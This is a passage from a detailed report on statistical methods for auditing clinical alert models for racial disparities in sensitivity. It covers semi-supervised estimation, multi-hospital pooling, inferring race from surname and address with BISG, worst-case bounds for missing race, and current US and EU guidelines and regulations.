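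However, the correction for each group has to follow a curve with only three parameters. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, found the same problem in simulations where the scores behaved differently across groups. With 400 labels, Ji's method substantially underestimated the gap, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, coverage fell below 40%.

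Gao and Gronsbell's own method, Infairness, estimates each unlabelled patient's probability of having had the event, m, from the model's score and other information such as age and insurance. It fits this relationship separately in each group. A group's sensitivity is then:

sum of m over flagged patients / sum of m over all patients

Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 unlabelled patients, and m is 30% for each flagged patient and 2% for everyone else. The estimated counts are then 30 flagged events and 18 missed ones, which gives a sensitivity of 62.5%. If the true risk among unflagged patients were 3%, the model would miss 27 events and its sensitivity would be 53%. The sensitivity estimate therefore depends heavily on a small risk that the auditor must estimate from a few missed events.

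Infairness guards against a badly chosen curve by including the score and the alert in the regression. The estimated probabilities then add up to the number of events among the labelled patients, both overall and among those flagged. With enough labels, the estimate approaches the true value even if the curve has the wrong shape.

The researchers applied the method to a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. They had labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Compared with using the labelled records alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated racial gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate by at least 43.5%, which makes an interval about 25% narrower. The audit found no significant difference between White and non-White patients, but it combined all non-White patients into one group.

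A deterioration alert would probably benefit less from unlabelled records. They help most when the available information leaves little doubt about the outcome, as a discharge summary may do for depression. In the worked example, even flagged patients have only a 30% chance of the event, so by Gao and Gronsbell's variance formula, the unlabelled patients would reduce the variance of the estimated sensitivity by only about 12%.

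The method also requires choosing at random which patients to label, either from everyone or within each group, so records that staff reviewed because of a complaint or an alert don't qualify. Kawano and colleagues showed the effect of biased selection on ratings of chatbot answers by making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. The estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and their intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. If the labelled and target populations differ in recorded characteristics, an auditor needs a further correction, such as the one that *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops.

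Each group also needs enough labels of its own. Infairness's intervals, like those of the other methods, became less reliable in a simulation with only about 40 labelled patients in the smallest group. A hospital with a limited budget for reading notes can label a larger random share of patients from its smallest groups. Infairness remains valid with this design, and the extra labels add real events where they are most needed.

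### Pooling hospitals

Other hospitals can supply real events in the same racial group. They don't have to share patient records, because counts of flagged and missed events in each group are enough to compare sensitivity. But adding the counts across hospitals can create a disparity that doesn't exist in any of them, as in this invented example.

| | Group A: flagged / events | Group B: flagged / events |
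|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 144 / 180 (80%) | 16 / 20 (80%) |
| Hospital 2 | 10 / 20 (50%) | 40 / 80 (50%) |
| Both | 154 / 200 (77%) | 56 / 100 (56%) |

The 21-point gap arises because most events in group B occurred in the hospital where the model works badly. Neither hospital would find a gap between the groups among its own patients, but the overall gap matters to anyone responsible for both hospitals because group B gets fewer warnings.

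A meta-analysis avoids this by calculating the disparity within each hospital and then taking a weighted average. Each hospital's weight is 1 / (SE² + τ²), where SE is the standard error of its disparity and τ is now the standard deviation of the true disparities across hospitals. If τ is zero, the model has the same true disparity at every hospital, and pooling is very effective.

Suppose ten hospitals each have as much data as the invented one, with a standard error of 11 points, and the average disparity is 15 points. If the true disparity is the same in all of them, the pooled 95% interval is 8 to 22 points. If the true disparities vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the average is 6 to 24 points, but the true disparity at a similar hospital outside the pool could be anywhere from 7 points in the small group's favour to 37 points against it. The simple formula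 gave the same range from the invented hospital's own data.

A hospital in the pool can use shrinkage to combine its own result with the average. For the invented hospital, this would give an interval of about 0 to 30 points if τ really is 10. Ten hospitals give only a rough estimate of τ, so this result also needs a sensitivity analysis.

Hospitals may differ because they use different alert thresholds, treat different patients, or record race and outcomes differently, so a pooled estimate can describe an individual hospital poorly. For example, in survival analysis, *Communication-efficient distributed hazard difference estimation for heterogeneous multi-site survival data* (2026) estimated the effects of patient characteristics across four datasets without combining the records, and its results almost exactly matched those from pooled records. But for congestive heart failure, the pooled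 estimate was close to zero (−0.0002), while one dataset showed a significant negative effect of −0.0027.

Small hospitals and small groups can also drop out of the pool. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) trained mortality models across hospitals but limited its main experiments to sites with at least 100 deaths. Some hospitals withhold counts below ten to protect privacy, which would remove many of the groups that pooling is meant to help. Analysts who have small counts should model them directly. Otherwise, a hospital that flagged all three of its events would have an estimated standard error of zero and get far too much weight.

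### Synthetic patients

Some researchers enlarge small groups with synthetic patients, which are computer-generated records that resemble real ones. Gao and Gronsbell describe this as another way to borrow information from the full labelled dataset, but it adds no observed events. A generator trained on 20 events from the small group can only repeat their patterns or fill the gaps with patterns from other groups, and the audit is supposed to test whether the other groups' patterns hold in the small group.

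Synthetic patients can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. If a generator produced 1,000 events for the invented hospital's small group and the model flagged 65% of them, the usual 95% interval would run from 62% to 68%, even though the hospital would still have only 20 real events. Synthetic patients can help test an audit's software or plan its sample size, but an auditor should not count them as evidence about a disparity.

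## What can be bounded when race is missing from the records?

If race is missing for some patients, an auditor can calculate the lowest and highest sensitivity a group could have, whatever those patients' race turns out to be. The range is narrow if few entries are missing. The P-WIN trial lacked race for fewer than 3% of its patients, but *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* found that American military health records had no race or ethnicity for about 63% of dependants. If race is missing for everyone, the auditor must use surnames, addresses or other proxies, and the range is usually much wider.

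### Race missing for some patients

In the invented hospital, the model flagged 13 of the small group's 20 events. Suppose there were four more events in patients of unknown race, and the model flagged two of them. Adding a flagged event to a group raises its sensitivity and adding a missed one lowers it, so the extremes are easy to find:

- Lowest: the two missed events belong to the small group and the two flagged ones do not, giving 13/22 = 59%.
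- Highest: the two flagged events belong to the small group and the two missed ones do not, giving 15/22 = 68%.

Suppose the model flagged k of a group's E known events and, among events with no recorded race, flagged F and missed M. The group's sensitivity then lies between k/(E + M) and (k + F)/(E + F).

The same four patients could also change the large group's sensitivity, which was 160 out of 200. The disparity is smallest if both flagged patients belong to the small group and both missed patients belong to the large group (160/202 − 15/22 = 11 points). It is largest if the reverse is true (162/202 − 13/22 = 21 points).

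These worst-case bounds do not include sampling error. Newcombe's interval runs from −6 to 32 points at the first extreme and from 2 to 42 at the second, so the combined interval is −6 to 42 points. The interval from the known events alone was −3 to 37. The four patients of unknown race therefore add less uncertainty here than the shortage of events does. If 40 events instead had unknown race, and 25 of them were flagged, the small group's sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 84% before accounting for sampling error.

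The auditor could instead drop patients whose race is unknown or impute their race (fill it in from other information). Either method gives a single figure but requires an assumption.

| Treatment of the four events | Small group's sensitivity | Assumption about the missing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 13/20 = 65% | Within the group, race is missing equally often for flagged and missed events |
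| Impute, with a 25% chance that each belongs to the small group | 13.5/21 = 64% | Patients with the same recorded details have the same racial mix whether or not their race is on file |
| Worst-case bounds | 59% to 68% | None |

The assumption behind dropping patients with no recorded race is doubtful if some of them arrive too ill to answer questions, as may have happened in the 2019 Stanford study. A model probably flags such patients easily, so leaving them out would make its sensitivity look too low, especially in a group whose race often goes unrecorded.

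*Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* compared four imputation methods in 5,309 children treated for staphylococcal infections at two Atlanta hospitals. The researchers tested the methods on 554 children, using individual and neighbourhood information. The best methods correctly classified race as Black, White or Other for 84% of them, and Hispanic ethnicity for 91%. Performance was worst for Hispanic children and those classed as Other. The test could include only children whose race was recorded, so it can't show how well the methods work for children whose race is missing.

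Accuracy is a poor way to judge multiple imputation, which had the lowest accuracy for race, at 74%. The method draws each missing value at random according to its probability and repeats this several times, so the final interval reflects uncertainty about the missing values. Always choosing the most likely race classifies more patients correctly, but it tends to misclassify patients from small groups as members of large ones.

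### Estimating race from surname and address

When nobody recorded race, the most widely used substitute in the United States is BISG. Health researchers introduced it in 2008. It starts with the racial mix of people who share the patient's surname and updates it, using Bayes' rule, with where the patient lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / sum of the same product over all races

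P(place | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in that place. The numbers below are for an invented surname and neighbourhood.

| | Black | White | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Members of the group who live in this neighbourhood, per 100,000 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 200 | 45 | 10 |
| Probability for this patient | 200/255 = 78% | 45/255 = 18% | 10/255 = 4% |

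If the neighbourhood figures for Black and White people were swapped, a patient with the same surname would have a 21% chance of being Black and a 75% chance of being White.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that this fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. The surname data are also incomplete because the Census Bureau's list covers only names that occur at least 100 times (about 160,000 names in 2010), according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*.

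### Accuracy by group

*Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordance statistics for BISG of 0.95 for Hispanic people, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander people, and 0.93 for both Black and White people. Concordance is the same as AUROC, so 93% of the time BISG gives a random Black person a higher probability of being Black than it gives a random person who is not Black. BISG therefore ranks people well, but many individual labels can still be wrong.

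Xin and colleagues used a version of BISG that adds first names to predict the most likely race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They then counted the labels that did not match the race the voter had reported.

| Self-reported race | Voters | Given the correct label | People with this label who belonged to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 74% |
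| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 20% |

The method labelled 140,072 Black voters as White, nearly a third of all Black voters. Error rates can be even higher for smaller groups. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* left out its BISG results for American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial people because the method is less reliable for them. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of US datasets with pre-assigned race, some of it imputed. In that study, more than 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native had a different label in the data.

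When patients' race is mislabelled, the groups mix and the measured disparity can shrink. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 65% for Black patients and 80% for White patients, and that labelling errors occur at the North Carolina rates whether or not the model flagged the patient. Measured sensitivity would then be about 68% and 78%, a gap of about 10 points instead of 15.

However, labelling errors are often related to the result being compared, and they can then make a gap between groups look larger or smaller. Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance premiums between racial groups. With self-reported race, the gap between Black and White voters was $2.66 a month. Random labelling errors alone would have shrunk it to $1.71, but with inferred race it grew to $3.42. The gap for Asian voters shrank from $2.04 to $1.77. The premiums were averages for each zip code, age and sex, so they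 were tied unusually closely to the addresses used to infer race.

### The likeliest race or a weighted average?

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. The threshold method gives each patient a single race if its probability is high enough, for example above 50% or 80%, and drops patients who do not reach the threshold for any race. The weighted method counts each patient fractionally, so an event in a patient with a 78% chance of being Black counts as 0.78 of an event in a Black patient. A group's weighted sensitivity is:

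sum of the group's probabilities over flagged events / sum of the group's probabilities over all events

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method goes wrong. They studied loan approvals. Regulators had by then used BISG to support a $98 million case against a car-loan company, and other researchers had found that BISG seemed to exaggerate disparities. The same reasoning applies to alerts. In the invented example below, two neighbourhoods, north and south, each have 100 events. Group A has 70 of the events in the north and 30 in the south, and group B has the rest. The threshold method therefore labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B.

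| True sensitivity | True disparity (A minus B) | Threshold method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everyone in the north, 60% for everyone in the south | 12 points | 30 points | 12 points |
| 80% for A and 60% for B in both neighbourhoods | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| North: A 85%, B 95%. South: A 55%, B 65% | 2 points | 26 points | 10 points |

In the first row, the model works better in one neighbourhood, and the threshold method counts the whole difference between neighbourhoods as a racial disparity. The weighted method gives the exact disparity because the model's sensitivity is the same for neighbours whatever their race. In the second row, sensitivity depends on race itself, and both methods miss most of the disparity because they average A and B patients who live near each other. In the third row, the model works slightly better for B patients than for their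 A neighbours, but most B patients live where it works badly, and both methods overstate the disparity.

Chen and colleagues give similar examples in which the threshold method turns a true gap of 40 points into 100 and a true gap of 10 into 46. They also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications with self-reported race, using only the census tract as a proxy. The threshold method overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted method understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants excluded from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. The lower threshold looked better only because two opposite errors partly cancelled, so that result may not hold elsewhere.

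For each group, the weighted method's error is the negative of the average covariance between belonging to the group and getting the result among people with the same proxies, divided by the group's share of the population. The method is therefore correct if race and the result are unrelated among people with the same proxies.

If a model doesn't use race and the proxies include every model input, patients with the same proxies always get the same prediction, so weighting correctly estimates the gap between racial groups in the share of patients the model flags. This does not hold for sensitivity, because patients with the same inputs can still differ in risk by race.

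A newer method, BIRDiE, allows results to differ by race within a neighbourhood. It assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the result among people of the same race with the same address and other recorded characteristics. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes this as using surname as an instrument for race. The assumption could easily fail in medicine. For example, Korean and Vietnamese patients would both count as Asian, but surnames can distinguish them, and the PREVENT equations were much less well calibrated for Korean patients than for Southeast Asian patients.

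### Why proxies give only a range

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that proxies for race generally cannot determine a disparity on their own, however much data the auditor has. They use the term "partial identification set" for the set of disparities consistent with the data.

The auditor has the hospital's records, which contain proxies, alerts and outcomes but not race, and another source, such as the census, which contains proxies and race but not alerts or outcomes. Suppose that in one cell, meaning all patients with the same proxies, 100 patients had events, the model missed 20 of them, and 30 of the 100 belong to the group.

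| | In the group | Not in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | ? | ? | 20 |
| Flagged | ? | ? | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The totals are known, but the four numbers inside the table are not. Any one of them would determine the other three, and neither dataset supplies the first. All 20 missed events could belong to the group, which would make its miss rate 20/30 = 67%. Or none could, which would make it 0%. If a is the group's share of the events and m is the share the model missed, the group's miss rate lies between:

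max(0, (a + m − 1)/a) and min(1, m/a)

If 95 of the 100 patients belong to the group, at most five of the 20 missed events can be in other patients. The group must then have between 15 and 20 missed events, so its miss rate is between 15/95 = 16% and 20/95 = 21%.

In a cell like that, the miss rate among the other five patients could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. To measure a disparity, the auditor also needs cells in which nearly everyone belongs to the other group. Suppose a second cell of 100 events has 5 from the first group and 95 from the second, and the model missed 35. Across both cells, the first group's miss rate is between 15% and 25%, and the second group's is between 30% and 40%. The disparity is between 5 and 25 percentage points, so the auditor can tell which group the model serves worse even though no patient's race is recorded.

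These examples assume that the auditor knows the racial mix of the patients who had events. The census gives only the mix of residents, which is far less useful when events are rare. Suppose a cell has 1,000 patients, 99% of them in the group, and the model flagged 40 of 50 events. The ten patients outside the group could account for ten of the flagged events or for all ten missed ones, so the group's sensitivity could be anywhere from 75% (30/40) to 100%. If 95% of the patients were in the group, the 50 others could account for all 40 flagged events, and the range would be 0% to 100%. For a mortality model, a death registry that records race could supply the racial mix of the patients who died.

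Kallus and colleagues applied their method to 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies. The ranges contained the true gaps in approval but were wide, and every range comparing one race with the rest included zero.

Their medical example, an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of the blood thinner warfarin, worked better. The data covered 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients. Genetic variants were strong proxies because they are related to both race and the right dose. These alone were enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients than for others. Adding patients' current medications narrowed the ranges further, but it remained unclear whether the algorithm favoured White or Black patients.

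### Assumptions that narrow the range

Proxies that better predict race or the result narrow the range without further assumptions. For example, in a cell where the model flagged every event, the miss rate is zero for every group, so auditors don't need to know the patients' race.

The strongest assumption is that race and the result are unrelated within each cell. It reduces the range to a single value, 20% for everyone in the cell above, by ruling out any disparity between patients with the same proxies. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption too unrealistic for proxies such as surname and address.

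They also tried a smoothness assumption, that the link between race and the result changes only gradually between similar cells, such as neighbouring incomes. With income as the only proxy, this narrowed the mortgage range enough to suggest that White applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but the size of any gap remained unclear. The data can sometimes show that a smoothness assumption is too strict but cannot confirm it.

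A hospital could also assume a limit on how much a group's miss rate differs from that of its neighbours. If the group's miss rate in the first cell is between half and twice that of everyone else there, its possible range shrinks from 0%–67% to 12%–31%. Clinicians can at least debate whether this limit is reasonable.

### Adding context to BISG

In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) improve the race probabilities by using the outcome, which ordinary BISG ignores. If loan refusals are more common among Black applicants, then a refusal is some evidence that an applicant is Black.

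The first method, cBISG, replaces the racial mix of a neighbourhood with the mix among its residents who had a particular result. It combines census counts with records of people whose race is known, and a weight between 0 and 1 controls the influence of the census. In the paper's small example, the census counts 5 White, 3 Black and 2 Hispanic people, and the records contain 2, 3 and 1. Multiplying the census counts by a weight of 0.25 and adding the records gives 3.25, 3.75 and 1.5, so the estimated Black share rises from 30% to 44%. The second method, MICSG, trains a model to predict race from the BISG probabilities, the result and other variables.

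A test of MICSG used 1,459,501 mortgage records from five eastern states, 70% for training and 30% for testing. BISG had to rely on census tracts alone because the records had no names, and its estimates of approval rates were especially poor for Black and Hispanic applicants. MICSG came closer to the true rates for all four groups. In a test on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, half of them used for training, cBISG estimated the racial make-up of each political party almost perfectly, while estimates from three versions of BISG were consistently too high or too low.

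These are large improvements, but the methods used self-reported race for about a million mortgage applicants and 100,000 voters from the same populations they were tested on. A hospital could use them only if it had race data for some patients and those patients were similar to the rest. It would still have to learn the racial mix of missed events from the few missed events with race on file, and an auditor with a random sample of such events could calculate sensitivity directly from them.

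### Few events widen both ends

A range calculated from proxies reflects only the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. With limited data, the auditor must also widen the range at both ends to allow for chance. Kallus and colleagues subtract 1.96 standard errors from the bottom end and add 1.96 to the top, which works in large samples. Because the counts here are small, the table uses Wilson's interval for the share of events missed in a cell. It treats the group's share of events as exact, and the model missed 20% of events in every case.

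| Group's share of events in the cell | Miss rate with unlimited events | With 200 events | With 20 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% to 67% | 0% to 87% | 0% to 100% |
| 95% | 16% to 21% | 11% to 27% | 3% to 44% |

In the second row, more events would greatly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from chance. In the first row, even unlimited events would leave a range of 67 points, and only better proxies, stronger assumptions or data on patients' actual race could narrow it. An auditor should report both ranges because they call for different remedies.

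### Recent clinical uses

Health researchers still use inferred race, and many assign each person the most likely category. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* did this for borrowers. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* had self-reported race for only 19% of a Massachusetts insurer's members and imputed it for the rest. The workers' compensation study added up the probabilities instead, and notes that BISG's designers did not intend it to label individuals.

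In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026) used inferred ethnicity to audit a model that detects airflow obstruction, a sign of chronic lung disease, from chest X-rays. They tested the model on 3,273 examinations of 708 patients in Ontario and assigned each surname its most likely ethnic category.

| Inferred ethnicity | Examinations with obstruction | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
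|---|---|---|
| White | 1,232 | 75% (70% to 79%) |
| Asian | 191 | 43% (29% to 56%) |
| Hispanic | 45 | 68% (43% to 91%) |
| Black | 51 | 82% (52% to 100%) |
| Unknown surname | 99 | 57% (40% to 74%) |

The 32-point gap in sensitivity between Asian and White patients was statistically significant. The comparison excluded patients with unknown surnames, but worst-case bounds can include them. These patients had 99 examinations with obstruction, of which the model flagged about 56 and missed 43. If all 56 belonged to Asian patients and all 43 to White patients, sensitivity would be 56% for Asian patients and 72% for White patients, and the gap would still be about 17 points. At the other extreme, it would be 41 points. Unknown surnames therefore can't explain the whole gap, although these bounds don't account for sampling error or wrong labels.

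Wrong labels are probably a bigger problem for the Black group. The surname data came from the American census, and the racial mix of people with a given surname may differ in Ontario. The researchers also had no addresses to help separate Black and White patients with the same surname. They describe the comparison between these groups as inconclusive. None of the 54 comparisons by sex, age or ethnicity passed their test for equivalence with a margin of 5 points.

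### Objections to inferring race

One objection to inferring race is that patients have not agreed to it. Some withhold their race because they fear discrimination, and inferring it overrides that choice. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* filled in race and ethnicity from patients' preferred language when at least 75% of that language's speakers belonged to the predicted category, and did so even for patients whose record was marked "Refused".

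Supporters of estimating race from names and addresses can reply that an audit needs only group totals. A hospital can use probabilities without labelling anyone, keep them out of the medical record and delete them afterwards. This addresses much of the privacy concern, though someone still has to process the names and addresses. It does less for patients who refused to report their race. Worst-case bounds seem better for these patients because the method doesn't require guessing anyone's race.

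Another objection is that inferring race replaces people's own identity with an official category. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, who designed methods for inferring race, believe people should be able to identify their own race. Errors also affect small groups most and can hide harm to them. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* gives an example from Scotland, where poor ethnicity records hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers.

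The main argument for inferring race is that some disparities would otherwise go unexamined. *IDEAL*, a project testing BISG on patient records in New York, suggests that the method can reveal which groups the data represent poorly, but does not present it as a replacement for self-reported race. This use is reasonable because a rough estimate can show where to collect better data even if it is too unreliable to show that a model is fair.

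In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) suggest asking patients and clinicians which groups a tool might harm. In 28 interviews and focus groups about three tools at Stanford, they identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by social circumstances or illness. An auditor can use interviews to choose which groups to examine, but not to measure a disparity in sensitivity.

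Where the law allows it, the hospital can also ask patients their race after the event. Sensitivity depends only on patients who had events, so when events are few, there are few patients to ask. The invented hospital would have to contact four patients or their families, who could decline to answer. If all four answered, the 10-point range caused by their missing race would disappear.

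## What do guidelines and laws ask, and what should follow an inconclusive audit?

Even with every patient's race on file, the hypothetical hospital cannot tell whether its model works worse for the smaller group. The estimated disparity is 15 points, with a 95% interval from 3 points in the smaller group's favour to 37 points against it. None of the main guidelines and laws states how precisely anyone must measure a model's performance in a subgroup, so they don't settle what the hospital should do next.

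| Document | Status | Results by subgroup | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models | Current since April 2024 | Yes, for key subgroups | Confidence intervals of any width |
| PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging such studies | Current since March 2025 | No | A "reasonable" sample size |
| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools (US) | In the published regulations in August 2026 | No | None |
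| Certification rules for health record software (US) | Requirements on predictive tools end by 1 January 2027 | Measures of fairness, until then | None |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices (US) | Draft of January 2025 | Recommended | Confidence intervals of any width |
| AI Act (EU) | Adopted in 2024, amendments proposed in November 2025 | Where appropriate | None |

### Reporting guidelines and actual practice

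The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. These include the model's performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. The paper should also report the number of events in each analysis, why the sample was large enough for the research question, and whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups. A shorter checklist for abstracts includes event counts and confidence intervals but does not mention subgroups, so someone who reads only the abstract may learn nothing about them.

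The checklist covers what researchers report. Collins and colleagues point out that it does not prescribe how to evaluate a model and is not a measure of quality. A paper could report a very wide interval for Black patients, as the P-WIN paper did, satisfy the item on subgroups, and still call its model fair.

Reviewers can judge a study's quality with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool with 34 questions, 18 of them about evaluating a model. Topics include whether the patients were representative and whether researchers defined the outcome in the same way for everyone. None of the questions is about results by subgroup. One is about whether the sample size was reasonable, but Moons and colleagues also warn against confusing bias, which is systematic error, with the imprecision that comes from a small sample. That distinction is correct, but it means that a study can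 have a low risk of bias and still provide almost no information about a group with three events.

Practice before these guidelines fell well short of them. Rountree and colleagues found no fairness metrics in the 45 influential papers from a November 2023 search, five months before TRIPOD+AI. Only 6 of the 24 papers with data on race or ethnicity stated that patients had reported it themselves. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers with such data, one racial or ethnic group made up more than half of the patients. The researchers add that people who calculate fairness metrics commonly give a single figure without an interval.

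The review covered only highly cited papers on two diseases, so newer or less prominent work may be better. In a quick search in January 2025, the same researchers found five recent models, for conditions such as pre-eclampsia and postnatal depression, whose developers made fairness metrics central to the evaluation. It is too early to tell from this review whether TRIPOD+AI has changed anything.

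Small samples are a wider problem. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025) report in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility* that most studies of AI prediction models do not justify their sample size. In separate guidance on models that predict when an event will happen, Riley and colleagues advise developers to list characteristics such as ethnicity at the planning stage, even if the model will not use them, and to check how many patients each subgroup needs.

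### American law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. It has three parts:

- Hospitals must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
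- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The provision took effect on 1 May 2025, according to *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

The second and third duties apply to most clinical models, even those without race as an input, because most use age or sex and either input is enough. P-WIN uses both. The third duty refers to the risk of discrimination in general, so on a plain reading a hospital should consider racial discrimination even if the model's only listed input is age. A model with none of the listed inputs falls only under the general ban. The rule does not require a hospital to measure performance by race, and it gives no numerical test of a reasonable effort.

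Another change may make the ban harder to enforce against race-free models. A model that ignores race but misses more events in Black patients is a typical example of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. In 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Section 1557 is a separate law, but its ban on racial discrimination relies on Title VI, so the change could weaken claims under both. Lexaris' *45 CFR Part 92* still listed the provision on decision support tools as current in August 2026, but hospitals should check whether it has changed since.

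Hospitals that buy models are also about to lose a source of information. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's training data, its known risks, how its developers validated it and its performance. The attributes also include measures of fairness, with no required precision. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label.

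The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed to remove 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification programme. The final rule removes only 14, but it also eliminates the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its scheduled publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the model card requirement therefore formally has less than a month left. After that, a hospital that wants a vendor's results by race will have to ask for them, preferably before signing the contract.

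### Medical devices and European law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews only software that counts as a medical device, which excludes many hospital models. The FDA and the British and Canadian regulators have set out ten principles of good machine learning practice. Riley and colleagues consider sample size directly relevant to at least three of them. One principle is that test plans should consider important subgroups, among other things. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report performance in subgroups, including those based on race and ethnicity, with confidence intervals. The principles and the draft guidance are advisory, and neither sets a maximum width for an interval.

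In Europe, audits often run into difficulty earlier, because data protection law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. They may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

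A provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. A hospital that uses a purchased model is a deployer, so the 2024 exception does not cover its own audit, although it may have other legal grounds. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, and postponing the duties for high-risk systems. A European hospital should confirm which version of the Act applies before it starts an audit. The Act also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its performance for specific groups where appropriate, but again does not state how precise the estimates must be.

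### Withholding the model

No rule settles the matter, so the hypothetical hospital has to decide for itself. Withholding the model makes the most sense if current care already works well for the smaller group, or if there is a specific reason to expect harm, such as an input that is often wrong for patients in that group. But if the hospital withholds the model, no one gets the alerts, including the patients the decision is meant to protect.

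Suppose the hospital's existing tool flags 40% of events in both groups, and each group has as many events each year as it had in the audit.

| | Small group: flagged each year | Large group: flagged each year | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool | 8 of 20 | 80 of 200 | 0 points |
| New model | 13 of 20 | 160 of 200 | 15 points |

Keeping the existing tool would preserve equality, but staff would miss the chance to respond to five more events a year in the small group and 80 more in the large one. Even if the new model's true sensitivity in the small group were 43%, the lower end of its interval, it would still be slightly better than the existing tool. A hospital deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore compare the model with current care in the small group, as well as compare the two groups.

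That comparison is also uncertain. Suppose the new model alone flagged six of the small group's events, the existing tool alone flagged one, and they agreed on the other 13. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. The new model may also produce more false alarms, and an earlier alert helps only if someone responds to it.

### Deploying the model and monitoring it

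If the model is probably better than current care for the small group, the hospital can deploy it and keep measuring. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, offer a way to decide whether better evidence is worth waiting for. They reason that the best choice is the one with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that expectation is. More data can improve the decision only by changing it. The most that any amount of data could be worth is the expected value of perfect information:

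EVPI = expected net benefit of choosing after learning the truth − expected net benefit of the best choice now

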